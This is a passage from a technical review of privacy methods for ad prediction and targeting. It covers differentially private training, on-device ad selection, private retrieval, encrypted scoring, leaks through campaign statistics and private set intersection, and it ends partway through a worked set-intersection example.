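Less noise in the average also allows a higher clipping limit. At an epsilon of 0.5 and a batch size of 1,024, a limit of 30 produced an AUC of 0.500, no better than guessing. The best result at that batch size was 0.750, with a limit of 1. AUC rose to 0.774 with batches of 16,384 and a limit of 30. This run also went through the data 64 times instead of 8, so the batch size does not account for the whole gain.

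Computing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 65,536 would take about 20 terabytes of memory, because one full gradient for this network takes up 312 MB at four bytes per number. Denison and colleagues avoided this with ghost clipping, which needs only the length of each gradient.

In a standard layer, an example's gradient consists of each input multiplied by each output's error signal. The gradient's length is the length of the input vector times the length of the error vector. For example, the inputs (3, 4) have length 5 and the errors (1, 2, 2) have length 3, so the gradient has length 15. The program can calculate this without forming the six products. It computes the lengths in a first pass. In a second pass, it multiplies each example's loss by the factor that clipping requires, and ordinary training code then produces the sum of the clipped gradients.

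With batches of 1,024, ghost clipping ran at 14.1 steps per second, compared with 14.2 for ordinary training. With batches of 524,288, it ran at 0.80 steps per second, compared with 0.96. A standard implementation of DP-SGD ran out of memory at a batch size of 64.

These figures are for a single training step. Training the final private click models took 150 passes through the data, while the model without protection needed five. Private training therefore took about 30 times as much computing in total, even though each step was almost as fast as usual.

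The epsilons reported in such studies may also be too low. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scalable DP-SGD* that the usual accounting assumes the program randomly chooses whether to include each example at each step. Most training systems instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, so every example appears once per pass. This removes some of the attacker's uncertainty. At small epsilons, shuffling needs considerably more noise for the same privacy guarantee.

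The researchers built a version that draws batches the way the privacy accounting assumes and scales to large datasets. On Criteo click data, it was about as accurate as shuffling at the same noise level, so companies can fix this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. Where they haven't, the true privacy guarantee may be weaker than the published one.

### Protecting only part of each record

DP-SGD treats everything in a record as secret, but a website's operator already knows which page an ad appeared on and when. In *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features*, Chua, Cui and colleagues (2024) protect only the label and some of the features. The label is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as a purchase. A sensitive feature might be whether the person had put the product in a shopping cart on another site.

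Their hybrid method divides the privacy budget between two phases. At an epsilon of 3, it works like this.

1. The program spends 1.8 of the budget on randomised response, which flips each label with a fixed probability, here 14%. It trains the model on these noisy labels and the non-sensitive features only.
2. It spends the remaining 1.2 on DP-SGD, which trains the whole model with the true labels and all features.

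Flipping labels greatly reduces accuracy when the outcome is rare. If 1% of displays lead to a purchase, about 15% of the labels are "yes" after flipping, and 94% of those are false. The program corrects for this in the loss function, in effect counting each "yes" as 1.198 purchases and each "no" as −0.198. This brings the average back to 1%, but the individual labels remain very noisy.

On the Criteo click data, the results depended heavily on how long the DP-SGD phase ran. The table shows the increase in AUC loss over a baseline of 0.1942.

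| Epsilon | Randomised response alone | DP-SGD, up to 3 passes | Hybrid, up to 3 passes | DP-SGD, 64 passes | Hybrid, 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 22.1% | 15.4% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 9.0% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 18.3% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 4.3% |

With 64 passes at an epsilon of 1, DP-SGD raised AUC loss by 9.7%, compared with 17.0% for three passes at an epsilon of 50. Extra computing thus helped accuracy more than giving up nearly all of the privacy guarantee. The 9.7% increase is also smaller than the 13.6% that Denison and colleagues reported for the same privacy budget. But Chua and colleagues could not run this many passes on their larger, confidential dataset, and real ad datasets are larger still.

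The hybrid method was best at an epsilon of 3 or more, but plain DP-SGD beat it at 1, where the labels in the first phase are mostly noise. The comparison also favours the hybrid method because that method protects less of the data. Criteo doesn't disclose what its features mean, so the researchers treated the even-numbered ones as sensitive. In a real system, the sensitive features might be the most useful, and protecting them could reduce accuracy more.

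### One ad event or one person

In the click experiments, epsilon applies to a single ad event, so the guarantee is weaker for people with many events. The program can limit this by capping the number of examples it keeps for each person. With a cap of 10, a personal epsilon of 3 requires training at an epsilon of 0.3 per example, and the δ for each person is about 55 times the δ for each example.

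A higher cap gives the model more data but also more noise. Chua and colleagues tested this by predicting conversions on another Criteo dataset, with 16 million displays over 30 days. Without protection, AUC was 0.841. The table shows the increase in AUC loss at a personal epsilon of 3.

| Examples per person | Randomised response | DP-SGD | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 10.1% | 4.3% |
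| 5 | 22.3% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 37.8% | 14.9% | 5.2% |

All three methods did best when each person contributed only one example. AUC was then 0.835 for the hybrid method, 0.827 for DP-SGD and 0.818 for randomised response. The hybrid method lost only 0.6 points while protecting each person's data as a whole, but only for features that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. At a per-person epsilon of 1, its AUC loss rose by 11.4%, close to the 12.4% for DP-SGD.

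Protecting single events at the same epsilon gave worse results than protecting all of a person's data, with increases of 11.0% for DP-SGD and 5.3% for the hybrid method. This is odd because stronger protection should not improve accuracy. Private training that keeps one example per person also protects every single event, so the event-level runs could have used the same method and done at least as well. The two sets of runs trained for different lengths of time, and the event-level settings were probably not the best available.

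A cap on examples per person also requires the company to recognise which examples belong to the same person. In Sebbar and colleagues' CriteoPrivateAds dataset, each person's identifier changes every day. A cap of one example per identifier would therefore allow someone 30 examples over the dataset's 30 days, and a daily epsilon of 1 could add up to 30. Limiting each person's contribution is easier in federated learning, because a phone combines all its owner's examples into one update, which the server can clip as a whole.

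### What newer methods add

Research since 2024 has improved on DP-SGD in several ways, but mostly on different tests, so the gains are hard to combine with the figures above. *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* (Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues, 2025), based on work at Meta, gives a more general definition of privacy for selected features. One test used Criteo data, with the numerical features public and the categories private. Accuracy was higher than with full protection, but the gain was smaller than the 10 to 20 percentage points found on a dataset of shopping records.

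The best approach for Criteo was to train on the public features first and then run a few steps of ordinary DP-SGD, which is simpler than the researchers' new algorithm. They used logistic regression, a much simpler model than Google's neural networks. They also warn that this kind of protection may not stop an attacker from finding out that a person is in the data, because the public features can identify that person.

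*Integrating Feature Correlation in Differential Privacy with Applications in DP-ERM* (2026) replaces the division into public and private features with a sliding scale of sensitivity. Less sensitive features need less noise, so the total noise is lower than in standard DP-SGD as long as some features are not fully sensitive.

Another way to reduce the damage is to make the noise in successive steps partly cancel, an approach described in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025). DP-SGD draws the noise for each step independently, so after 100 steps the accumulated noise in each number of the model is typically 10 times that of one step. Suppose the program instead subtracts half of the previous step's draw from each new one. The draws then have to be about 15% larger for the same privacy guarantee, if each example is used once and its batch is not secret,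 but the accumulated noise after 100 steps is only about 5.9 times that of one DP-SGD step.

Many versions of this method have to store several past sets of noise, each as large as the model, which takes a lot of memory when the model has a large embedding table. *DP-λCGD* (2026) links the noise only between neighbouring steps and needs almost no more memory than DP-SGD. It outperformed DP-SGD in experiments that did not include ads.

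*RPWithPrior* (2026) offers a better way to add noise to labels when predicting amounts rather than clicks. Its tests included 16 million clicks from Criteo, where the label is the value of the resulting sale in euros. The largest sale was 62,459 euros, so plain noise that could hide any amount up to that would typically be tens of thousands of euros at an epsilon of 1, far more than most purchases. The new method and an earlier unbiased one gave the best results. Like all methods that protect only labels, it leaves the features unprotected.

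Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues at Meta argue in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) that labels need special attention. Models memorise labels particularly easily because labels affect the loss most directly, and a company can leave out a sensitive feature but cannot train without labels. The researchers developed a test of how much a finished model reveals. An attacker receives a mixture of true labels and labels generated by an earlier version of the model, and tries to tell them apart. The attacker's success rate gives a lower bound on the real epsilon. Unlike most such tests, this one doesn't require changes to the training data, so companies could use it on live ad models.

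An average loss in accuracy can hide large differences between people. Parsarad and Wagner tested four recommenders on film ratings and Yelp reviews. At an epsilon of about 1, the best one, a neural network trained with DP-SGD, lost less than 10% on a score that is higher when relevant items are near the top. Two models based on matrix factorisation lost more, especially for people with niche tastes. This is consistent with how embedding tables work, since the rows for unpopular items are trained on few examples but receive as much noise as the other rows.

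### Noise on each device or on the total

DP-SGD relies on a trusted party to add noise centrally, and accuracy falls much further without one. Suppose 10,000 phones each hold a "yes" or "no", and a company wants to count the "yes" answers at an epsilon of 1. A trusted server can add up the true answers and add noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Without a trusted server, each phone gives its true answer 73% of the time. The company can correct for the known error rate, but the count will typically still be off by about 96. With a million phones, the error stays at about 1.4 with a trusted server but grows to about 960 without one.

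Randomised response adds noise to each label in the same way, which is why it did badly at small privacy budgets in Google's tests. Alemari and colleagues also added local noise to the models that browsers sent, which lowered AUC by 7 to 9 points.

The problem is worse when a device reports one of many values. Chrome's Protected Audience, a system for running ad auctions in the browser, allowed an advertising company to receive 12 bits of information about a person's history. Twelve bits can encode 4,096 different values. Chrome applied randomised response to the whole value, and Sebbar and colleagues give the probability of reporting the true one as

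p = e^ε / (e^ε + 4,095).

| Epsilon | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 3.5% |
| 8.3 | 50% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 12.9 | 99% |

Chrome used an epsilon of about 12.9, so only 1% of the reports were wrong. Sebbar and colleagues call the loss of accuracy negligible, and rank the noise as the least harmful of three limits the system placed on ad models. But an epsilon that high also gives negligible protection. At an epsilon of 1, about one report in 1,500 would have been true, and the signal would have been nearly useless for bidding on an individual display. No setting gives both a strong guarantee and a usable signal about one person. A company could get useful information from strongly protected reports only by combining very large numbers of them, and central noise works much better for that.

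### Can a personalised ad be private at all?

The trade-off in Chrome's signal reflects a more general conflict between differential privacy and personalisation. Under strict differential privacy, the choice of ad must not depend much on any one person's data, including the viewer's. If a system shows tent ads to a keen camper 90% of the time, then at an epsilon of 1, swapping the camper's history for anyone else's can reduce this probability by a factor of at most 2.7, so everyone else would have to see tent ads at least 33% of the time.

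Machanavajjhala, Korolova and Das Sarma (2011), in *Personalized Social Recommendations*, proved a limit on how accurate recommendations drawn from a social network can be when the links between people, or between people and products, must stay private. A typical system recommends whatever shares the most connections with the person.

1. Only a few items are good recommendations for a given person, and millions are bad. An accurate system must usually pick a good one, so some bad item has a tiny chance of being picked.
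2. Adding or removing a small number of links, t, would turn that bad item into the best one. The system would then have to recommend it often.
3. Privacy limits how much each change of a link can raise the item's chance, to a factor of e^ε. All t changes together can raise it by a factor of at most e^(εt).
4. If t is small, this is not enough to get from a tiny chance to a large one. The system must therefore recommend bad items fairly often from the start.

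The proof measures accuracy as the average usefulness of the recommendations, as a share of the best possible. With n items, of which k have a usefulness above a fraction 1 − c of the best, accuracy can be at most

1 − c(n − k) / (n − k + (k + 1)e^(εt)).

Machanavajjhala and colleagues give an example with 400 million items, 100 good ones, c = 0.99 and t = 150. At an epsilon of 0.1, no system can guarantee an accuracy above 0.46. The limit depends heavily on t, the number of link changes required. At an epsilon of 1, the same formula limits accuracy to 0.015 when t is 10 and to 0.99 when t is 20.

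Many people have few links. In a sample of 96,403 Twitter accounts, with an epsilon of 1, the highest possible accuracy was below 0.03 for 95% of the accounts tested. A standard private algorithm's accuracy was below 0.01 for 98% of them. The least connected people got the worst recommendations, though they have the most to gain from good ones.

The usual reply is that people don't need protection from their own data. If only the camper sees the tent ad, it reveals nothing new. Joint differential privacy, which *Differentially Private Matrix Completion Revisited* (2017) applies to recommendations, formalises this idea. It lets a person's own recommendations depend fully on their data, but requires that what everyone else receives reveal little about that person.

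Matrix factorisation can satisfy this rule naturally. The server adds noise while training the lists of numbers for the items, then publishes those lists to everyone, like a notice on a billboard. Each person's device works out its owner's private list from the owner's true history and uses it with the published lists to rank the items. *Private Alternating Least Squares* (2021) trains a recommender under this rule, and *Sample-Efficient Personalization* (2022) notes that the billboard approach allows much more accurate private models.

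But this reply alone does not refute the 2011 result, because Machanavajjhala and colleagues already exempted the recipient's own links in their experiments, and the recommendations were still poor. They were poor because the useful information came from a handful of other people. If someone has only one friend, and a site recommends what that friend bought, the recommendations reveal the friend's purchases, and any noise strong enough to hide them would make the recommendations no longer useful.

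Most ad models instead learn patterns from millions of records, such as that people who look at tents tend to click on sleeping bags. No single person has much influence on such a pattern, so noise can hide each person's contribution with little loss of accuracy. The viewer's own history is then used to personalise the ads. The 2011 limit therefore applies strongly to ads based on what a few friends bought, and much less to ads based on the viewer's own behaviour. Ads for rare interests fall in between, because only a few people's records support the pattern.

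Joint privacy can also cover bidding. *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) studies an advertiser with a fixed budget. Information about one person can influence the advertiser's later bids that others observe. The method limits this influence but still lets the advertiser use each person's context when bidding on that person's display.

All of this assumes that only the recipient sees the ad chosen for them. In an ordinary system, the ad server sees it too, and can infer from a tent ad that the recipient likes camping. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) describes a design that keeps the person's features on the device and applies differential privacy to what leaves it, including the chosen content and the person's response. Each report from the device concerns one person, so adding noise to it involves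 the same trade-off as Chrome's 12-bit signal.

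## Can the ad be chosen without revealing the person's interests?

Noise can protect the people whose records trained a model, but the viewer's own interests must still affect which ad appears. The simplest way to hide those interests from the ad server is to send the device more ads than it needs and let it choose. This works with ordinary web technology, but a device can store only a small share of all ads. Other designs let the device fetch data from a large server without revealing which data it is fetching, or let the server score ads using encrypted interests. These designs can choose from more ads but need far more computation.

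### Downloading more ads than the person will see

*Adnostic* (Toubiana, Narayanan and colleagues, 2010) describes a browser extension that works out a person's interests from their browsing history. When the person opens a page with an ad slot, the ad network sends about 20 ads that suit the page, each labelled with its topics. The extension shows the ad that best matches the person's interests. It downloads all 20, because requesting a single ad would reveal the choice.

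The ad network sends several ads and the extension shows one, but the network still has to bill the right advertiser. If advertisers pay per click, billing works as usual, because Adnostic does not hide clicks. If they pay per display, Adnostic uses a form of homomorphic encryption that can add encrypted numbers.

1. The extension encrypts the numbers 0, 1 and 0 separately and returns them. It adds a proof that exactly one of them is 1, which does not reveal which one. With 20 ads, the proofs take up about 6 KB.
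2. The network multiplies each encrypted number by the price of a display, say 2 cents, and adds the results to encrypted running totals for the three ads. The second total rises by 2 cents and the others by nothing, but the network cannot tell which one changed.
3. At the end of the month, an independent organisation that holds the key decrypts the totals.

The extra downloads delay the ads. In one test, the extension fetched ten banners of 50 KB for every slot, or 500 KB to show a single ad. One of the four test websites had 13 ads on a page, so the browser needed 130 connections, but Firefox allowed only 30 at a time. On the other three websites, the ads appeared later but the page loaded almost as fast as before.

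Adnostic's 20 ads are also a small selection, and they are matched only to the page. Toubiana and colleagues noted that the targeting systems of the time sorted people into 25 to 100 groups, so one ad per group would cover every interest. That was a fair argument then, but Alibaba's ranking stage now compares 400 ads that earlier stages have already matched to the person's history.

*Privad* (Guha, Cheng and Francis, 2011) keeps a larger stock of ads on the device. The person's computer subscribes to channels, each covering one broad interest for one gender, language and region. It encrypts each subscription and sends it to the ad company through a proxy run by a different company. The proxy's operator can see who is subscribing but not which channel they chose, while the ad company sees only the channel. The computer then discards ads that do not suit its owner, such as those aimed at married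 people when the owner is single, and chooses among the rest.

Guha and colleagues estimated from records of Microsoft's search ads that a channel would carry about 2,000 ads and that the average person would need two channels. The download would be less than 100 KB a day if the ads were compressed and stored locally, but these were text ads of 250 bytes each. If each ad were 50 KB, like Adnostic's banners, 2,000 ads would take up 100 MB.

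A local stock of ads also goes out of date. Only 54% of the ads on a channel had been there the day before, so a computer that updates once a day may lack many of the current ads. But locally stored ads appear quickly. Privad filled an ad slot in 31 milliseconds, while Google's ads at the time typically took 670. More than 2,000 volunteers tried the system, but the researchers assigned target groups to the ads at random, so the trial did not measure how well local profiles select ads.

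Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, began selecting ads locally in 2019. The browser downloads a catalogue of ads for the user's country and picks from it with models that Brave trains on public web pages, not on users' data. Brave reports that people clicked on 9% of its ads, compared with 2% for conventional advertising. This is weak evidence that the matching works, because the ads were system notifications shown to people who had opted in and received rewards for their attention.

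A full catalogue also scales poorly. *PrivateFetch* (Mughees, Pestana and colleagues, 2021), a study with several Brave researchers, puts a catalogue of a million ads at about 1 GB per user. Brave's newer formats avoid the problem by using hardly any personal information. In AdExchanger's *Why Ad-Blocking Browser Brave Introduced Its Own Ads* (March 2026), the company's head of advertising says that its search ads depend only on the query and the country, and its full-page ads in new tabs only on the country, so neither format needs a profile, on the device or elsewhere.

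### PriCoRec: the cloud makes a shortlist and the phone ranks it

PriCoRec, the 2026 system by Liu and colleagues, lets the cloud do most of the narrowing without the most sensitive facts about the person.

1. A retrieval model picks 1,000 ads.
2. A second model in the cloud scores them using only the features it may see, such as the ad's identity and the context of the request, and keeps 100.
3. The cloud sends the phone these 100 ads with their features and scores.
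4. A small model on the phone combines the cloud's score with private features, such as age and gender, and ranks the 100 ads.

Both ranking models are neural networks of the same type. The cloud's model has three layers and stores 32 numbers for each category, while the phone's has two layers and stores four numbers for each. The phone's model can be smaller because the cloud's score already summarises most of what the larger model has learned.

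The cloud has incomplete information about the person, so a shortlist of 100 similar ads would be risky. Liu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for similarity during training. For two ads with a similarity of s, the penalty is −ln(1 − s²), which is 1.66 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0.29 at 0.5. For a longer list, the formula replaces 1 − s² with the determinant of the table of all pairwise similarities, which also shrinks when ads resemble each other.

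The table shows how often the ad a person clicked remained a candidate after each stage. The methods used for comparison include a plain version of the same networks, a version trained with DP-SGD and two federated methods.

| Dataset | Features kept on the phone | Clicked ad in PriCoRec's 100 | In the phone's top ten: plain version | Best rival | PriCoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMCC | 5 of 27 | 50.4% | 10.7% | 11.4% | 13.9% |
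| TaobaoAd | 8 of 19 | 68.3% | 15.2% | 17.4% | 21.7% |
| Ali-CCP | 9 of 23 | 47.7% | 20.3% | 21.0% | 24.1% |

PriCoRec beat every rival on all three datasets. On TaobaoAd, the cloud's shortlist contained 68.3% of the ads that people went on to click, and the phone can't recover the ones the cloud dropped. The best rival's shortlist contained 67.9%, so most of PriCoRec's gain in the top ten came from the phone. Passing on the cloud's score therefore probably helped more than penalising similar ads.

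On TaobaoAd, PriCoRec took 10.32 milliseconds (9.81 in the cloud and 0.51 on the phone), compared with 11.62 for a system that ran entirely in the cloud. On OpenMCC, PriCoRec was slightly slower than the cloud-only system, at 5.08 milliseconds compared with 4.86. These totals leave out the time to send 100 ads to the phone, which on a mobile network could easily be longer than both computing times. Still, the computation takes up little of the roughly 100 milliseconds available for an ad.

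Larger models on the phone ranked ads better. The clicked ad came first in 4.51% of cases with a model of 7.7 MB, 5.51% with 15 MB, 6.51% with 22.2 MB and 7.51% with 29.4 MB. The improvement is plausible, but the figures are oddly regular, since each step adds exactly one percentage point. None of them matches the main results for any of the datasets.

### How strong is the evidence for PriCoRec?

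The experiments do not show how much accuracy a company would lose by moving the sensitive features to the phone. Liu and colleagues leave the necessary comparison, with a cloud model that uses all the features, to future work. They tested the speed of a cloud-only system but give no accuracy figures for it. The competing models all used the same division of features as PriCoRec, so its lead over them measures the value of its two additions, not that of the private features.

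Dividing the data between phone and cloud protects less than it seems to. Liu and colleagues define detailed behaviour as data for the phone only, but they let the cloud use people's shopping behaviour on TaobaoAd and the sequence of their past actions on OpenMCC. In those two tests, mainly the profile stays on the phone, such as gender and occupation, and a server with someone's shopping history could often guess parts of that. The person's history stays on the phone only in the Ali-CCP test, which makes it the most relevant of the three. PriCoRec's lead there was 3.1 percentage points.

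PriCoRec's lead is not good evidence that local selection works better than noise or federated learning. DP-SGD adds noise, which normally lowers accuracy, yet the DP-SGD version beat the plain one in the top ten on every dataset, by 2.1 points on TaobaoAd. The paper doesn't report epsilon, so the noise may have been very weak, or the plain version may have had poor training settings. FedCAR, one of the two federated methods in the comparison, comes from research on models that generate data, not on recommendation.

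The paper also does not explain how the phone's model learns from features that never leave the phone. The public datasets already contain those features in one place, but a company that adopted PriCoRec would need a way to train on them. It could train on people who agree to share their age and occupation, though the model might then fit everyone else less well. It could also use federated learning, with the losses and leaks described earlier. Even the smallest of the phone models would use about 1.9 GB of traffic per phone over 123 rounds, the number AdFL needed with 50 visitors. Or phones could upload encrypted records to enclaves, as Google's keyboard does. Without one of these methods, PriCoRec protects people when it chooses an ad but not when it trains the model.

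### Fetching a row or an ad without naming it

A model that ranks ads by the person's history needs the rows of the embedding table for the items in that history. The phone can't store the full table, so it uses private information retrieval to fetch those rows without revealing to the server which ones they are.

*GPU-based Private Information Retrieval for On-Device Machine Learning Inference* (Lam, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses two servers with identical copies of the table. Suppose the table has four rows, containing 5, 8, 3 and 9, and the phone wants the third. The list (0, 0, 1, 0) would select it. The phone splits this list into two lists that look random but add up to the original, as *SecEmb* does for updates, and sends one to each server. Each server multiplies each number in its list by the matching row of the table and returns the total.

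| Server | List from the phone | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 7, 4, 1 | 10 + 56 + 12 + 9 = 87 |
| 2 | −2, −7, −3, −1 | −10 − 56 − 9 − 9 = −84 |

The phone adds the answers and gets 3. Neither server can tell which row the phone wanted unless the two compare their lists. For a table with a million rows, each list would be 16 MB, so the phone instead sends each server a 1,280-byte key from which the server can compute its list.

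The servers have to process every row for every request, because skipping any would require information about which row the phone requested. On one graphics processor, a lookup took 1.4 milliseconds in a table with a million rows and 4.2 milliseconds in one with four million. At that rate, a lookup among Alibaba's 50 million ads would take about 50 milliseconds, and 100 lookups for a long history would take five seconds.

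In Lam and colleagues' design, the servers can reduce the work by dividing the table into sections and having the phone request one row from each. If the phone wants two rows from the same section, it has to give one up, which can make the prediction worse. The servers can also keep the most popular rows in a small extra table that is quick to search. The phone must send a fixed number of requests to each table, adding dummy requests if necessary, because the number sent to each could otherwise reveal whether someone has unusual tastes or how many things they bought.

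Storing recent rows on the phone should help most. In a real-world recommendation model that Lam and colleagues studied, the five most important private features needed 105 rows per prediction on average, but only 2.44% of the features were new since the person's previous request. A phone that stored the old rows would need only two or three new ones. It could also fetch rows soon after the person views an item, before any ad slot appears. This matters because the whole process, including the network and the phone's computation, took up to half a second in their tests, several times longer than the time available to choose an ad.

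In a test with ad data from Taobao, where each prediction needed fewer than three rows, one graphics processor served 64,000 predictions per second with no loss of accuracy. It served 256,000 when the researchers accepted a drop in quality of up to 0.5%. For film recommendations, which needed 72 rows each, the figures were 2,821 and 5,476. But the Taobao model was not much better than guessing, with an AUC of only 0.58. A more accurate model that relied more on the person's history might lose more accuracy when rows are missing.

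The two servers must belong to organisations that do not share what they receive. Lam and colleagues suggest that companies could run second servers for one another. PrivateFetch needs only one server and retrieves whole ads instead of embedding rows. The browser turns its owner's interests into the number of a group of ads using SimHash, which numbers a list of values according to which side of several random dividing lines it falls on. Similar lists usually fall on the same sides and so get the same group number. The browser then encrypts this number, and the server uses homomorphic encryption to select the group without learning which one it is.

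Fetching 30 ads from a catalogue of more than a million took 40 seconds and 192 KB of traffic, compared with about 1 GB for downloading the whole catalogue. Forty seconds is 400 times too slow to fetch ads while a page loads, so the browser has to fetch them in advance. Mughees and colleagues put the running costs at less than 1% of average ad revenue. But the design does not support an auction for each page view, the method many websites use to sell ad space, and it relies on other systems to report clicks.

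*AdVeil* (Servan-Schreiber, Hogan and Devadas, 2021) combines the same two techniques, private retrieval and grouping by similarity, and adds private reports so that the network can charge advertisers correctly. *ObliviAd* uses secure hardware for the retrieval, so people have to trust the hardware instead of a second company.

### Scoring ads under encryption

With private retrieval, the phone must still run the rest of the model, which a company may want to keep secret. With homomorphic encryption, the server can run the entire model on encrypted features and return an encrypted click probability. In *HE-LRM*, Mahajan, Garimella and colleagues (2025) built the first complete system of this kind for click prediction models that use embedding tables.

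The tables are again the main difficulty. A server cannot look up an encrypted row number, so the phone has to encrypt a list with a 1 at the right row and zeros everywhere else. The server then multiplies this list by the table. The Criteo click dataset has 33.8 million rows in 26 tables, and an encrypted list for all of them would take more than a gigabyte per prediction.

Mahajan and colleagues shrink the tables by writing each row number in base 4 and storing a small table for each digit. In a table with 16 rows, for example, row 14 is 2 + 3 × 4, so its digits are 2 and 3. The server adds the entry for 2 in the first small table to the entry for 3 in the second. Two tables of four rows replace one of 16, and ten million items need only 12 such tables, with 48 rows in total. Because items now share entries, the model can no longer learn a completely separate list of numbers for each. AUC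 falls steadily as compression increases.

The table shows how long one prediction takes on one powerful graphics processor. The last two columns add the time for uploading the encrypted features.

| Compression of the tables | Server time | Upload | Total at 100 Mbit/s | Total at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31,180 times | 0.154 s | 7.8 MB | 0.8 s | 0.2 s |
| 707 times | 0.159 s | 9.7 MB | 0.9 s | 0.2 s |
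| 59 times | 0.183 s | 48 MB | 4.1 s | 0.57 s |
| 12 times | 0.247 s | 207 MB | 16.8 s | 1.90 s |

The 0.15 seconds is far shorter than the 88 to 103 seconds that the same predictions took on one thread of an ordinary processor. It is also close to the limit for live systems, which Mahajan and colleagues put at 0.066 to 0.15 seconds. They leave out upload time by assuming that phones have already sent their encrypted features to the server. Phones could send a person's long-term profile in advance, but not what the person did a moment ago.

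But each prediction covers only one ad, and choosing an ad means comparing many. The server can process several predictions at once, up to the limit of its memory, but it managed at most about 51 per second. IVE, a 2026 method that sends a more compact request and leaves more work to the server, reached about 57 per second on the same machine. Scoring the 400 ads in Alibaba's ranking stage would take seven or eight seconds on one such processor. Dividing the ads among many processors would still be too slow, because a single prediction takes about 150 milliseconds and the ad has to appear within about 100.

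HE-LRM encrypts every feature. A system designed for ads could encrypt only the person's features, since the ad server already knows which ads it is scoring, and this may avoid some of the work. For now, encrypted scoring is slightly too slow for a single ad and far too slow for a full ranking stage. PriCoRec's phone model ranks 100 ads in under a millisecond, so local ranking is the better choice when the company is willing to put a small model on the phone.

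### What the chosen ad gives away

Even if a system hides how it chose an ad, the ad itself can reveal the person's interests. If the browser requests only the ad it will show, the server that delivers the image learns the choice. Private retrieval prevents this, as does downloading every candidate ad, which is Adnostic's approach. Toubiana and colleagues also suggest an option that takes fewer resources, in which a separate delivery company supplies the chosen ad under a contract that forbids it to tell the ad network. The website that carries the ad may also see it. *Betrayed by Your Ads!* (Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran, 2012) showed that targeted ads expose private data to others besides the ad provider.

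The second risk comes from campaign statistics. Korolova (2010), in *Privacy violations using microtargeted ads*, demonstrated several ways to extract private information from Facebook through its advertising system. For example, an advertiser that knows a woman's employer, town and university might choose targeting criteria that only she meets. It could then run two copies of the campaign, one for people who are interested in men and one for people who are interested in women. The advertiser would learn her stated preference from which copy records a display, even if she has hidden it from everyone on the site and never clicks the ad.

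Korolova reported the findings to Facebook in July 2010 and received a prompt response. But Faizullabhoy and Korolova (2018) found that Facebook's newer targeting tools still allowed privacy violations, and that an advertiser could show an ad to a single person without that person knowing they were the only one who saw it.

Adnostic's encrypted billing has the same weakness. If the network sends an ad only to Alice and the decrypted total shows one display, the network knows that the ad matched her interests. Toubiana and colleagues propose rounding the totals or adding a little noise. Rounding alone is easy to defeat. If the system rounds to the nearest hundred, an advertiser can view the ad 49 times from its own accounts. The reported total is then 0 if the target did not see the ad and 100 if she did. A minimum audience size has a similar flaw because an advertiser can fill the audience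 with fake accounts.

Adding noise to the display count works better. At an epsilon of 1, noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 is enough to hide whether one particular display took place, and it makes no practical difference to the bill for a campaign with 10,000 displays. An advertiser that can repeat the same test many times could average out the noise, so the system also has to limit the total privacy budget.

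Even with noise in the reports, advertisers can still learn about their audience as a group. Hogan, Chator and colleagues (2025) argue in *Making Sense of Private Advertising* that researchers have mostly studied private targeting and private reporting separately. Each may be reasonable by itself, but together they can give advertisers new information about the people who saw an ad. Hogan and colleagues prove that no system combining the two can offer perfect privacy.

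Clicks are the hardest to protect, because they take the person straight to the advertiser's website. Toubiana and colleagues describe an ad labelled "wrist watches" that actually offers people five dollars to click. The extension shows it only to people interested in watches, so everyone who clicks reveals that interest. The label could also name an illness. Local selection can make this worse, because a browser holds far more information about its owner than an ad server does. Guha and colleagues admit that Privad's more precise targeting gives dishonest advertisers more information than the systems of the time did.

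Ad networks can review ads and reject those whose content does not match their label. This stops the five-dollar trick but not an honest-looking ad for a diabetes product. A proxy could hide the visitor's network address after a click, but it would not help once the visitor gives their name to place an order.

Another remedy is to show each ad to some people who do not match. Suppose 1% of people have diabetes, and the browser shows a diabetes ad in half of the ad slots seen by people with the illness and in 0.5% of those seen by everyone else. About half of the people who see the ad then have diabetes. If both groups are equally likely to click, the advertiser can be only about 50% sure that someone who clicks has diabetes, instead of almost certain. But an honest advertiser pays for twice as many displays to reach the same number of patients. The protection is also weak, because people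 with diabetes are 100 times as likely as others to see the ad, which corresponds to an epsilon of 4.6. At an epsilon of 1, about 97% of the displays would go to people without the illness.

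## Can an advertiser and a platform train together without swapping customer records?

When someone clicks an ad and goes to a shop's website, the platform that showed the ad knows what the person viewed and clicked, and the shop knows whether they bought anything. A model that predicts purchases works best with both kinds of data, but the two companies may not want to share that data with each other.

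In vertical federated learning, organisations that hold different facts about the same people train a model together. The advertiser and the platform first find out which customers they share, then train one neural network, with half of it at each company.

### Finding the shared customers

The companies need an identifier they both hold, such as an email address or phone number. Exchanging hashed email addresses would protect little, because either company could hash every address it knows and look for matches. They can instead use private set intersection, a protocol that finds the entries two lists share without revealing the others.

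In one common method, each company encrypts both lists with its own secret key. This works because the order of the two encryptions doesn't affect the result. Suppose a public rule turns email addresses into small numbers, so that Ana is 2, Ben is 3, Cai is 4 and Dee is 9. The platform knows Ana, Ben and Cai, and the shop knows Ben, Cai and Dee. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 47.

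1. The platform raises its numbers to a secret power, 3, and sends the results: 8, 27 and 17.
2. The shop raises these to its own secret power, 6, and returns 25, 6 and 14 in the same order.
3. The shop raises its own customers' numbers to the power of 6 and sends 24, 7 and 12. The platform raises these to the power of 3 and gets 6, 14 and 36.
4. The platform finds 6 and 14 in both lists. They are second and third in its own list, so the shared customers are Ben and Cai, and it tells the shop which entries matched.

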